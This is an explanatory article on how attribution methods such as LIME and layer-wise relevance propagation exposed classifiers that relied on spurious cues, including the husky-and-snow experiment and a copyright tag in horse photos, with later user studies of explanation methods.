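# How Explanation Methods Exposed Clever Hans Classifiers, 2016 to 2019

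## What a Clever Hans classifier is and why accuracy does not reveal it

A Clever Hans classifier is a computer program that sorts examples into categories and scores well by relying on a feature unrelated to what the categories mean. For example, it might recognize horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, or wolves by the snow behind them. Between 2016 and 2019, several research groups exposed such classifiers with methods that mark which parts of an input drove a prediction. Some groups then used the same kind of method to retrain classifiers not to rely on the wrong features.

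Clever Hans classifiers are named after a horse in early 1900s Berlin that answered questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, the teacher Wilhelm von Osten, believed that Hans could count, read and calculate. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly 98 percent of the time when the questioner knew it and 8 percent of the time when nobody present did. Hans was right 89 percent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 percent of the time when large blinders blocked his view. Questioners were involuntarily jerking their heads slightly upward when he reached the right number of taps, and Hans stopped when he saw the movement.

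A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "horse" or "no horse". An algorithm learns the rule connecting the two from examples that people have labelled, called the training set. It adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until the classifier's answers match those labels as closely as possible. Because a classifier could do this by memorizing the examples, developers keep some labelled examples out of training and test on those. The share the classifier labels correctly is its held-out accuracy.

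A spurious cue is an input feature that correlates with the label in the collected data but is not part of what the label means. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces such cues to two origins. Some reflect real patterns in the world, such as waterbirds appearing on water more often than landbirds. Others come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the bird would be the spurious cue instead of the water. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about a hospital tag on an X-ray of a child's hand. The tag has no clinical bearing on the child's age, but recognizing this takes knowledge of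 the field.

Training does not discourage a classifier from using these cues. The algorithm receives images and labels but no description of a horse, so it can use any feature that helps it match the labels, whether or not that feature is part of the animal. A tag that always looks the same can even be easier to learn than a horse, since horses vary in colour, pose and distance from the camera.

### A tag on twenty horses

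Suppose a developer collects 1,000 photos, 100 of which show horses. One photographer took 20 of the horse photos and printed a small tag in the corner of each. No other photo has a tag. The rule "a tag means a horse" never mislabels a tagged photo, and it finds 20 of the 100 horses. The developer picks 800 photos at random for training and holds back the other 200. The table shows the average result of such a split, along with 200 photos from another source, where 20 show horses and none has a tag.

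| Photos | Horses | Tagged horses | Horses the rule finds | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 800 | 80 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 92% |
| Held-out, 200 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| From elsewhere, 200 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |

The rule finds a fifth of the horses in both the training photos and the held-out photos. Equal performance on the two usually means that a classifier has learned something general, but this one has learned nothing about horses. Accuracy also hides the sharp drop in performance on the outside photos, because a program that always answers "no horse" scores 90 percent.

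A trained classifier would probably use the tag along with real evidence, which makes the problem harder to notice. Suppose it can recognize three quarters of horses by shape alone and also labels every tagged photo a horse. It then finds 60 of the 80 untagged horses and all 20 tagged ones, or 80 percent overall. On photos from elsewhere, it finds 75 percent. A developer could easily attribute that difference to chance or to harder pictures.

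Another random split would not help. The rule would fail on the held-out horses only if all 20 tagged photos landed in the training set, which happens in about one split out of 90. Averaged over many splits, the result is still a fifth. Collecting more photos from the same source would not help either if the photographer keeps tagging his horses. The held-out figure correctly estimates how the classifier will do on further photos from the same collection, where a tag does mean a horse, but it should not be read as a forecast for photos from anywhere else.

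The numbers above are invented, but Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found a source tag on about a fifth of the horse pictures in a public benchmark. A text classifier shows how much the two kinds of accuracy can differ. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell internet discussion group messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. Its held-out accuracy was 94.0 percent. They then built an external test set, meaning one from a different source than the training data, with 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier scored 57.3 percent on it, when guessing would give 50. One of its cues was the word "Posting", which appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those messages were in the atheism class.

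Ribeiro and colleagues also trained the same classifier on a cleaned version of the data, from which they had removed many of the features that would not generalize. Held-out accuracy fell to 88.6 percent, but accuracy on the web pages rose to 69.0 percent. Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by held-out accuracy would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

So a developer who has an external test set without the cue can use it to expose a Clever Hans classifier, but not to identify the cue. The cleaned classifier still lost almost 20 points on the web pages, and the two scores alone are not enough to determine how much of that loss came from leftover cues and how much from ordinary differences between web pages and forum posts. Finding the feature responsible requires examining individual predictions.

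### Attribution methods before 2016

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input, such as a word in a text or a pixel or patch in an image, contributed to a single prediction. Scores drawn over an image as colours form a heatmap, also called a relevance map. If a classifier relies on a tag in the corner of a horse photo, a faithful heatmap would be brightest in that corner.

One family of methods changes the input and measures how the output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. They wanted to know whether an image network was locating the object or just using the surroundings, which is the same question Clever Hans classifiers raise. In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped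 sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". They concluded from three such examples that the network does locate objects. Three photos are weak evidence for a claim about a network with 1,000 categories, and the same paper describes one internal feature that responded to background grass in several otherwise dissimilar pictures. Zeiler and Fergus mainly wanted to understand why these networks performed so well and to build better ones. After inspecting the early layers, they shrank the filters and improved the accuracy.

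Methods of this kind need no access to the inside of the classifier, but they can underrate redundant features. If the outline of a horse and the tag would each be enough for the label, covering either one alone changes the prediction little, so both get low scores. Researchers had met this problem before image networks became popular. In 2008, Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed comparing predictions for every possible choice of omitted features, which accounts for combinations but takes a lot of computation, since 20 patches allow over a million choices. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, tries a sample of altered copies and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions.

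The other family works back from the output through the model. Its simplest member is the input gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input value changes slightly. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the class probability at that input. A positive entry means that increasing the feature would raise the probability of the class, and its size gives the strength of the effect. For classifiers that output only a label, they fitted a second, smoother model to the classifier's predictions and used that model's gradient. They had in mind drug discovery, where chemists modify promising compounds step by step. Identifying the part of a molecule behind a prediction of toxicity would help chemists choose the next modification.

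Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to map which pixels most influence a large image network's score for a class. Near a given image *I*, they approximated the score by a linear function, *S*(*I*) ≈ *w*·*I* + *b*, where *w* is the gradient and has one entry for each colour value of each pixel. The map shows the largest absolute value among each pixel's colour entries. Computing it takes a single backward pass, the operation that training already uses. They used the maps to locate objects without training on object outlines, and in a 2013 competition the method had a localization error of 46.4 percent, against 29.9 for the winner, whose method was not restricted to image labels. This use assumes that the most influential pixels lie on the object. A Clever Hans classifier violates that assumption, and a localization program built on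 one would draw its box around the tag.

Baehrens and colleagues themselves noted that gradients give no explanation where the class probability peaks, because the gradient there is zero. If a tag has already pushed the probability of "horse" close to its peak, a small change in the tag may therefore have very little effect on the output.

Relevance methods divide the score itself among the inputs. If the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the gradient for a pixel is its weight, but its share of the score is the weight times the value, so a pixel with the value 0 contributes nothing even if its weight is large. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, extended this division to networks with many layers, requiring the shares in every layer to add up to the same total. Of the four groups,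 theirs came closest to the later use, because they wanted a human expert to be able to check from a heatmap whether the classifier's decision was valid.

### Confirming a cue and discovering one

Someone who already suspects the tag can use a heatmap to check whether the classifier relies on it, and someone with no suspicion can use one to look for problems. Baehrens and colleagues separated these two uses in their chemistry experiment. They trained a model on laboratory tests of whether compounds cause mutations in DNA, describing each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed gradients for 4,512 test compounds. Nine of ten substructures already known to cause mutations had positive gradients, and all five known to counteract them had negative ones.

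They called this reassuring, but noted that the check required knowing the answer beforehand. So they ranked all 142 substructures by average gradient, to see whether a chemist without that knowledge could have found the harmful and protective ones. Nine of the ten harmful substructures came out near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the five protective ones had a mean rank of 138. The tenth harmful substructure ranked 81st because very few compounds contained it. The result is encouraging for discovery, although they still needed the published list to know which of the high-ranking substructures were actually harmful. Averaging over thousands of compounds made sense because each of the 142 features had a name and meant the same thing in every molecule. This is harder with photographs, because the pixel in the lower left corner has no fixed meaning from one photo to the next.

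A developer who already suspects the tag can easily check whether the classifier relies on it. The developer looks at the heatmap of a tagged horse photo and then makes an input edit, which means removing or inserting the suspected cue to see whether the prediction changes. Discovering the tag takes more luck. If the developer inspects the heatmaps of five random horse photos, there is a 32 percent chance that none of them has a tag, and with ten photos the chance is still about 10 percent. Finding a rarer cue would take many more photos. Even with a tagged photo, the explanation method has to score the tag highly and the developer has to recognize the bright corner of the heatmap as a fault.

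Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help people detect a classifier's reliance on a spurious cue, with and without advance warning. They planted a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of the training images, so that they knew what the resulting models relied on. They then asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants were told in advance which kinds of cue to expect. Without that warning, none of the three kinds of explanation tested, including a gradient heatmap, enabled people to detect the reliance on the cue. With the warning, the evidence favoured only a method that tests the model for a concept the user names beforehand, and only when the cue was visible. The heatmap did not clearly help even the participants who had been warned, although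 in the paper's measurements without people, attribution methods did pick up visible cues that the experimenters knew about.

The study covers one task and a few explanation methods, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) directly challenges its conclusion. That paper compares different types of explanation on a common scale when nobody knows the cue, and argues that some of them may be effective in that case.

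## A planted flaw shown to people: huskies, wolves and snow

In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with explanations from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), to see whether the explanations would help the students find the flaw.

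### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME replaces the classifier with a much simpler model that only has to be accurate for inputs close to the one in question. For a photo, the procedure has five steps:

1. A standard image-processing program divides the photo into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels.
2. LIME makes many altered copies of the photo and greys out a random selection of patches in each. The number of patches it keeps also varies at random.
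3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of one label, such as "wolf".
4. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original photo, so a copy with one grey patch counts for more than a copy with twenty.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the patches each copy keeps, using at most *K* patches.

The weights of those *K* patches are the explanation. A positive weight means keeping the patch raises the probability of the label. For text, LIME deletes words instead of greying out patches.

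In symbols, *x* is the photo, *f* is the classifier and *z* is an altered copy. A list of ones and zeros, *z′*, records which patches the copy keeps. A candidate explanation *g* adds up the weights of those patches, *g*(*z′*) = *w*·*z′*. LIME chooses the candidate that minimizes

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*)

where *L* measures how badly *g* matches the classifier near *x*, and *Ω* measures how complicated *g* is. Ribeiro and colleagues made *Ω* infinite for any model with more than *K* non-zero weights, which turns it into a hard limit. For *L* they used a weighted squared loss, summed over all the copies:

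*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) = Σ *π*(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))², with *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²)

*D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and *σ* sets how quickly a copy's influence fades. A copy at distance *σ* has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance 0.02. Finding the best *K* patches exactly would take too much computation, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a regression method that pushes the weights of less useful patches to zero. It then fits the weights of the selected patches by least squares. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

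Suppose a photo contains two patches of snow, A and B. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 when at least one patch is visible and 0.1 when both are grey. Covering one patch at a time would score both at zero, because the probability would stay at 0.9. LIME also tests a copy with both patches grey. If all four combinations count equally and the linear model includes a constant, the best fit is 0.3 plus 0.4 for each visible patch.

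| Patch A | Patch B | Classifier's probability of "wolf" | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| visible | grey | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| grey | visible | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| grey | grey | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Both patches get a weight of 0.4, so the user learns that the snow matters. But the fit is off by 0.2 in every row because a sum of weights cannot show that either patch alone is enough. Its value for the intact photo is 1.1, which is not a possible probability.

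Weighting the copies by closeness to the original shrinks the scores. If each grey patch halved a copy's influence, A and B would get 0.27 each, and if each patch cut it to a tenth, they would get 0.07 each. The more weight LIME gives to near-identical copies, the closer its scores come to those from covering one patch at a time.

The same pattern appears in a real network. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) examines an Inception network's labelling of a husky photo as "Eskimo dog", with 83 percent probability. LIME gave the two most important of the photo's 11 patches weights of about 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first patch visible, the probability was 77 percent, and adding the second raised it to 81. Anyone reading the weights as separate contributions would expect a much larger rise.

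Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no linear model may faithfully approximate a strongly non-linear classifier, even close to one input. They also noted that patches cannot express some rules. If a classifier labels every sepia photo "retro", no single patch is responsible. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies of the input and reporting that to the user.

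### The husky experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues hand-picked 20 training photos so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They ran the photos through the early layers of Inception and trained a logistic regression classifier on the resulting features. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

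The 27 students had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten photos with the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow labelled a husky and a husky in snow labelled a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the two animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had mentioned snow, background or something equivalent, and the majority decided.

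| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Of the 27 students, 25 named the background and 3 trusted the classifier, so at least one did both. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that the students who mentioned snow before seeing the explanations had also speculated about other patterns, and that students were much more certain about the snow afterwards.

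The paper describes its sample as small, but chance is not the study's main weakness. At least 13 students newly named the background. If students who changed their answer had been equally likely to switch in either direction, a shift this lopsided would occur in fewer than one in 800 experiments. The evidence for the drop in trust is weaker. Chance would produce such a drop in between one in 128 and one in 22 experiments, depending on how many students switched each way, which the published totals do not show.

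The design makes it hard to attribute the change to LIME. The same students saw the same photos twice, and the paper describes no comparison group that saw them twice without explanations. The second look gave students more time to find the pattern, and being asked again how the algorithm works may have suggested that their first answer was incomplete. The ten photos were enough to work out the rule, because all five animals the classifier labeled wolves were in snow and none of the five it labeled huskies were. Twelve students had mentioned the background before they saw any explanation.

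The experiment also had no sound classifier for comparison, so a student who became suspicious of every classifier after seeing how it worked would have counted as a success. The experiment would have needed both good and bad classifiers to show that explanations help people tell them apart.

Because Ribeiro and colleagues planted the flaw, they knew what the classifier relied on and could score the students' answers as right or wrong. But they chose a cue that filled much of the picture, that anyone can recognize, and that separated the training photos perfectly, so the result gives little evidence of how people would do with a small or unfamiliar cue.

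### Whether greyed-out snow still looks like snow

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so LIME cannot remove a patch and has to paint over it. Ribeiro and colleagues described the hidden patches as greyed out, but according to Sokol and Flach, LIME fills each patch with its own average colour. For snow, that colour is off-white, and they argued that a mosaic of off-white patches still resembles snow. Hiding the snow might then barely change the classifier's output. They therefore doubted the importance that the 2016 paper had attached to the snow.

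They tested how the fill colour affected the prediction for the husky photo. When they painted over all but one of the 11 patches, each in its average colour, the probability of "Eskimo dog" fell only from 83 to 77 percent. When they used black instead, it fell to 9 percent. Part of that fall came from the network switching to a very similar breed, "Siberian husky", which it now gave 59 percent. Even so, the average-colour version clearly left a lot of information in the picture.

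These figures do not transfer directly to the 2016 classifier. Sokol and Flach used a pretrained network that distinguishes several breeds of dog, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues had trained theirs on 20 photos with two labels. An off-white fill would also make LIME understate the importance of the snow, not exaggerate it. In the example with patches A and B, suppose that greying out both left the probability of "wolf" at 0.8 instead of 0.1, because the grey still resembled snow. Each patch would then get a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.4. Yet the explanations in the husky experiment evidently did draw attention to the snow, since many more students named it afterwards. One possible reason is that the early layers of an image network respond to local texture, which a flat colour erases. Rerunning the original classifier with several fill colours would settle the question.

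The evidence that the 2016 classifier relied on the background comes from how the researchers selected the training photos and from the classifier's behaviour on the 60 further photos, not from LIME. The objection matters more for someone using LIME to search for an unknown cue. Snow, fog, clear sky and blurred backgrounds all have fairly uniform colours, so an average-colour fill can leave them almost intact and give them scores that are too low. Sokol and Flach noted that small patches have the same problem, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

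A single fixed colour creates other problems, because it works only if the colour itself does not affect the prediction. The husky classifier associated light backgrounds with wolves, so a light grey patch over dark grass could have raised the probability of "wolf". Black is not neutral either. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out parts of the image made explanations of a widely used network, ResNet-50, indistinguishable from random ones, including those from LIME. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, also from 2020, Sokol and Flach considered covering a patch with another object or retouching it to match the surroundings. Both would hide the content more naturally, but they are hard to automate and mostly need patches that each contain a complete object.

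How an image is divided into patches also affects what LIME can reveal. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examined classifiers that sort scanned documents by type. On the public benchmark RVL-CDIP, the classifier used identification codes printed on the pages as a shortcut, and LIME with ordinary superpixels often obscured this. Patches that followed the documents' layout helped to reveal the shortcut and gave stable results with fewer altered copies.

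LIME picks the altered copies at random, so two runs on the same photo can give different explanations. Garreau and Mardaoui proved in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (2021) that the explanations settle around a fixed limit as the number of copies grows. But that limit depends on the patches and the fill, so a developer who chose them badly would get a stable but misleading explanation, however many copies they used.

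### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran two studies with the classifiers they had trained on the 20 Newsgroups collection to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. These studies were better designed than the husky experiment. Deleting a word from a text actually removes it, so the fill problem does not arise. The researchers could also check the outcome against the web pages, where the cleaned classifier had outperformed the original despite its lower held-out accuracy.

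In the first study, workers recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk judged which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. They knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for up to six messages, with up to six words highlighted per explanation. The researchers randomized the positions of the classifiers and the order of the messages.

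The study tested four combinations of explanation method and message selection, with 100 people in each. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler "greedy" procedure, which deletes the most influential words one after another until the prediction changes. The messages were either a random sample or a varied set picked by a procedure called SP-LIME. In each combination, most workers chose the better classifier. LIME did better than the greedy procedure with both ways of picking messages, and the varied set did better than the random one.

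This study did include a better and a worse classifier, so general suspicion could not have produced the right answer. It also compared LIME with another method. But no group saw the messages and predictions without highlighted words, so the study cannot show how well the workers would have done without the highlighting. Ribeiro and colleagues cited an earlier study in which people did not notice the serious problems in 20 Newsgroups even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes. That suggests the messages alone are not enough to reveal such problems, although the people and the task were different.

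In the second study, other workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Each looked at ten messages with ten highlighted words per explanation and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers then deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. Ten workers in the first round produced ten new classifiers. Five more workers examined each of those, which produced 50, and a final round produced 250. None of the workers knew that the web pages existed.

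Average accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds, and it rose more when SP-LIME picked the messages. Each worker took an average of 3.6 minutes, so the three rounds leading to a finished classifier took just under 11 minutes. With SP-LIME, the workers removed an average of 200 words, of which 174 were selected by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them. This is the most convincing of the human studies in the paper because the researchers measured whether the repaired classifiers worked better on data from a different source, rather than interpreting statements about trust. Comparison with a group that deleted words without explanations, or from a plain list of the most frequent words, would have shown how much of the gain was due to LIME.

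A similar design is still used for images. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a study with classifiers that base their predictions on concepts people can understand. Participants mark the concepts that seem irrelevant so that the researchers can remove them. The task instructions give the story of wolves and snow as an example of what can go wrong, so participants start with a clear idea of what to look for.

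Ribeiro and colleagues had also used simulated users to test how well explanations guide the choice between two classifiers. They added ten artificial words to book and DVD reviews. Each word was more common in one class in the training data, but equally common in both classes in the final test data. They then trained pairs of classifiers whose accuracy was almost the same on validation data, which had the same misleading pattern as the training data, but differed by at least 5 percentage points on the final test. The simulated user distrusted every artificial word that appeared in an explanation and picked the classifier that depended less on such words. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the better classifier more often than the greedy procedure did. The gradient explanations of Baehrens and colleagues were only slightly better than guessing.

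The simulation shows that the explanations contained useful information, but it assumes that the user recognizes every bad word, which real people may not do. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a program trained on heatmaps could detect that a classifier relied on a planted cue even where the heatmaps showed nothing obvious to a person.

### Later studies with comparison groups

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) came closest to replicating the husky experiment in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They used a similar set of wolf and husky photos and the same version of Inception, and they confirmed that explanations can help people in this case. They did not test LIME itself. Each of their 242 Mechanical Turk participants saw only one kind of explanation.

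Colin and colleagues tested understanding instead of asking about trust. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photos with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new photos without seeing explanations. The classifier was wrong on half the photos, so a participant who just named the animal would match its answers only half the time. One group saw no explanations while studying. Another saw dummy heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the photos and had nothing to do with the classifier. Colin and colleagues pointed out that the 2016 experiment had no dummy heatmaps to rule out the possibility that any coloured overlay helps by making people pay more attention.

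The table shows the percentage of the classifier's answers that participants predicted correctly after each round.

| Shown with the study photos | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| Dummy heatmap | 53.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| Plain gradient | 53.9 | 69.6 | 73.3 |
| Gradient times input | 65.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.4 | 72.8 | 73.2 |
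| SmoothGrad | 68.7 | 75.3 | 78.0 |
| Occlusion | 71.0 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |

Only occlusion, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM were significantly better than no explanation. Occlusion is the sliding-square method of Zeiler and Fergus, SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM builds a coarse heatmap from the later layers of the network. The dummy heatmap did slightly worse than no explanation, so the gain from these three methods did not come from extra attention.

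LIME would probably have helped as well, since it most resembles occlusion. Both hide whole patches and measure the effect. These methods may suit this task because the cue is a large area of background. Colin and colleagues suggested that the plain gradient gives scattered, noisy maps when a classifier relies on something so coarse. In a second task, participants learned how a classifier used fine details to tell two families of leaves apart. The plain gradient was among the best methods in that task, while Grad-CAM and occlusion gave no significant benefit.

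In a third task, 241 participants predicted a standard image network's answers on photos of red foxes and kit foxes, which the network often confused. None of the six methods helped them. Colin and colleagues attributed this to what heatmaps leave out. A heatmap can show that a classifier relied on the ears, but not whether it relied on their shape, size or colour. The husky experiment was an easy case for this kind of explanation, because seeing that the heatmap covers the snow is nearly enough to guess the rule.

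The dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which heatmaps did not clearly help people detect a flawed classifier, also included a sound one. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people not warned about possible cues, the median rating for the flawed classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3, the middle of the scale, with each of the three kinds of explanation. For the sound classifier, the median was 4 with or without a SmoothGrad heatmap, so the heatmap did not simply lower every rating. Among people who had been warned, the median for the flawed classifier with the heatmap was still 3. It fell to 2 only with the method that tests for a concept the user names.

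SmoothGrad helped people predict the wolf classifier's answers in one study but did not lead people to reject a flawed dog-breed classifier in the other. These results do not contradict each other, because the tasks differed in several ways, including the kinds of cue and what the participants had to decide. Someone who can predict a classifier's answers may still not conclude that it is unfit for use. The students in the husky study had an advantage in judging this because they had taken machine learning courses, which cover how classifiers can fail on new data.

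Explanations can also increase trust in a classifier that does not deserve it. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested this with 83 people in three separate groups. The groups all saw explanations of a biased model, but with different amounts of "trust junk", meaning extra material that might make the model seem fair and useful. The paper concludes that such material leads people to support the model when they should not. The participants were recruited online, and the model discriminated by race or gender, which is harder to see in an explanation than a patch of snow.

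## A flaw found in a public benchmark: horse photographs and a copyright tag

In December 2015, Bach, Montavon and three colleagues reported in *Analyzing Classifiers* that a horse classifier trained on a public benchmark relied on a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. They found this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method they had introduced that July with one other colleague. The tag had been in the benchmark since 2007, whereas the snow in the husky experiment was included deliberately to mislead the classifier. They presented the final version at a computer vision conference in 2016 as Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues; Sebastian Bach was by then publishing as Sebastian Lapuschkin. The group added further tests in its 2019 paper on Clever Hans predictors.

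The benchmark, PASCAL VOC 2007, contains 9,963 photographs. Its labels cover twenty kinds of object, such as horses, boats, sheep and cars, and a rectangle called a bounding box marks the position of each object. One photograph can show several kinds of object, so a classifier for this benchmark consists of twenty yes-or-no detectors, one for each kind. The researchers compared two classifiers, a deep neural network and an older type called a Fisher vector classifier.

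### The Fisher vector classifier

A Fisher vector classifier starts from features that people designed, whereas a deep network learns its own. A fixed program describes each small patch of a greyscale copy of the photograph by the directions in which its brightness changes. The patches overlap and come in several sizes, and an average photograph has about 69,000 of them. A statistical model, fitted beforehand to patches from the training photographs, represents 256 typical kinds of patch. For each kind, the classifier records how many of the new photograph's patches lie close to it, how far they deviate from it on average, and how much they vary. It does this for the whole photograph, for three strips and for four quarters, and joins the results into one list of about 330,000 numbers, the Fisher vector. The detector for each class multiplies every number by a learned weight, adds up the results,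 and reports the class as present if the total is above zero.

Because each quarter of the photograph is described by its own set of numbers, a detector can learn to respond to a pattern only when it appears in the bottom left.

### How LRP divides a score among the pixels

LRP starts with the score that a classifier gives to one class and passes it back through the model until every pixel has a share. For a neural network, it works as follows:

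1. Run the photograph through the network and record the score for the class, such as "horse".
2. Assign the whole score to the output neuron for that class, as its relevance.
3. Divide the relevance of this neuron among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions.
4. Add up the shares that each lower neuron receives from the neurons above it. The total is its own relevance.
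5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 layer by layer down to the pixels, and draw the pixels' relevance as a heatmap.

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If input *i* has the value *x<sub>i</sub>* and its connection to neuron *j* has the weight *w<sub>ij</sub>*, it contributes *z<sub>ij</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>w<sub>ij</sub>*. With *z<sub>j</sub>* as the sum of all contributions to neuron *j*, the sharing rule is

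*R<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*z<sub>ij</sub>* / *z<sub>j</sub>*) · *R<sub>j</sub>*

where the sum covers every neuron that input *i* feeds. The shares of each neuron's relevance add up to the whole, so no relevance appears or disappears between layers. This property is called conservation. It means that the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original score, and that each pixel's number is its portion of that score.

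Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 8 and two inputs. If they contribute 3 and 1, the sum is 4, and the inputs receive three quarters and one quarter of the relevance, or 6 and 2. If they contribute 3 and −1, the sum is 2, and they receive 12 and −4. The negative share marks evidence against the class, and the total is still 8.

The rule breaks down when contributions almost cancel. With 3 and −2.9, the sum is 0.1 and the shares are 240 and −232, so a neuron of modest relevance could dominate the heatmap. Bach and colleagues had therefore given two modified rules in their original paper on LRP. The epsilon rule adds a constant *ε* to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum, to keep it away from zero:

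*R<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *z<sub>ij</sub>* / (*z<sub>j</sub>* + *ε* · sign(*z<sub>j</sub>*)) · *R<sub>j</sub>*

With *ε* = 2, the contributions 3 and −2.9 receive about 11.4 and −11.0 instead of 240 and −232. But relevance is no longer conserved. The contributions 3 and −1 now receive 6 and −2, which add up to 4, so half of the relevance is lost.

The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

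*R<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*α* · *z<sub>ij</sub>*⁺ / *z<sub>j</sub>*⁺ − *β* · *z<sub>ij</sub>*⁻ / *z<sub>j</sub>*⁻) · *R<sub>j</sub>*, with *α* − *β* = 1

Here *z<sub>ij</sub>*⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, *z<sub>j</sub>*⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions, and the terms with a minus sign are defined the same way for negative contributions. Positive and negative contributions can no longer cancel, and the condition on *α* and *β* preserves the total. Bach and colleagues also tried a third option in the preprint, which distributes the relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. It also preserves the total, but it no longer distinguishes evidence for the class from evidence against it.

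The table shows what each rule does with the same neuron, which has a relevance of 8 and contributions of 3 and −1.

| Rule | Share of the input contributing 3 | Share of the input contributing −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sharing | 12 | −4 | 8 |
| Epsilon, *ε* = 2 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 | 16 | −8 | 8 |
| Alpha-beta, *α* = 1, *β* = 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Absolute size | 6 | 2 | 8 |

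The first input receives anything from 6 to 16, so two heatmaps are only strictly comparable if the same rule produced both.

LRP also works for models other than neural networks, and according to Fraunhofer HHI, the research institute where part of the group works, later versions cover recurrent networks and clustering. For the Fisher vector classifier, the detector's score is a constant plus one term for each number in the Fisher vector, so LRP sets each number's relevance to its term plus an equal share of the constant. It then divides each number's relevance among the patches that contributed to it. Finally, it spreads each patch's relevance evenly over the pixels the patch covers, which makes these heatmaps coarser than those for the network.

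Patches often deviate from a typical kind of patch in opposite directions, so their contributions can cancel. To choose a rule for this stage, Bach and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring patches first, 100 at a time up to 10,000, and measured how fast the score fell. They substituted random patch descriptions from the statistical model instead of altering pixels, because a blurred area can look like sky or water. They ran the test five times for each of 5,774 correct detections. The score fell faster than when they replaced patches in random order, and the epsilon rule with *ε* = 100 gave the best heatmaps.

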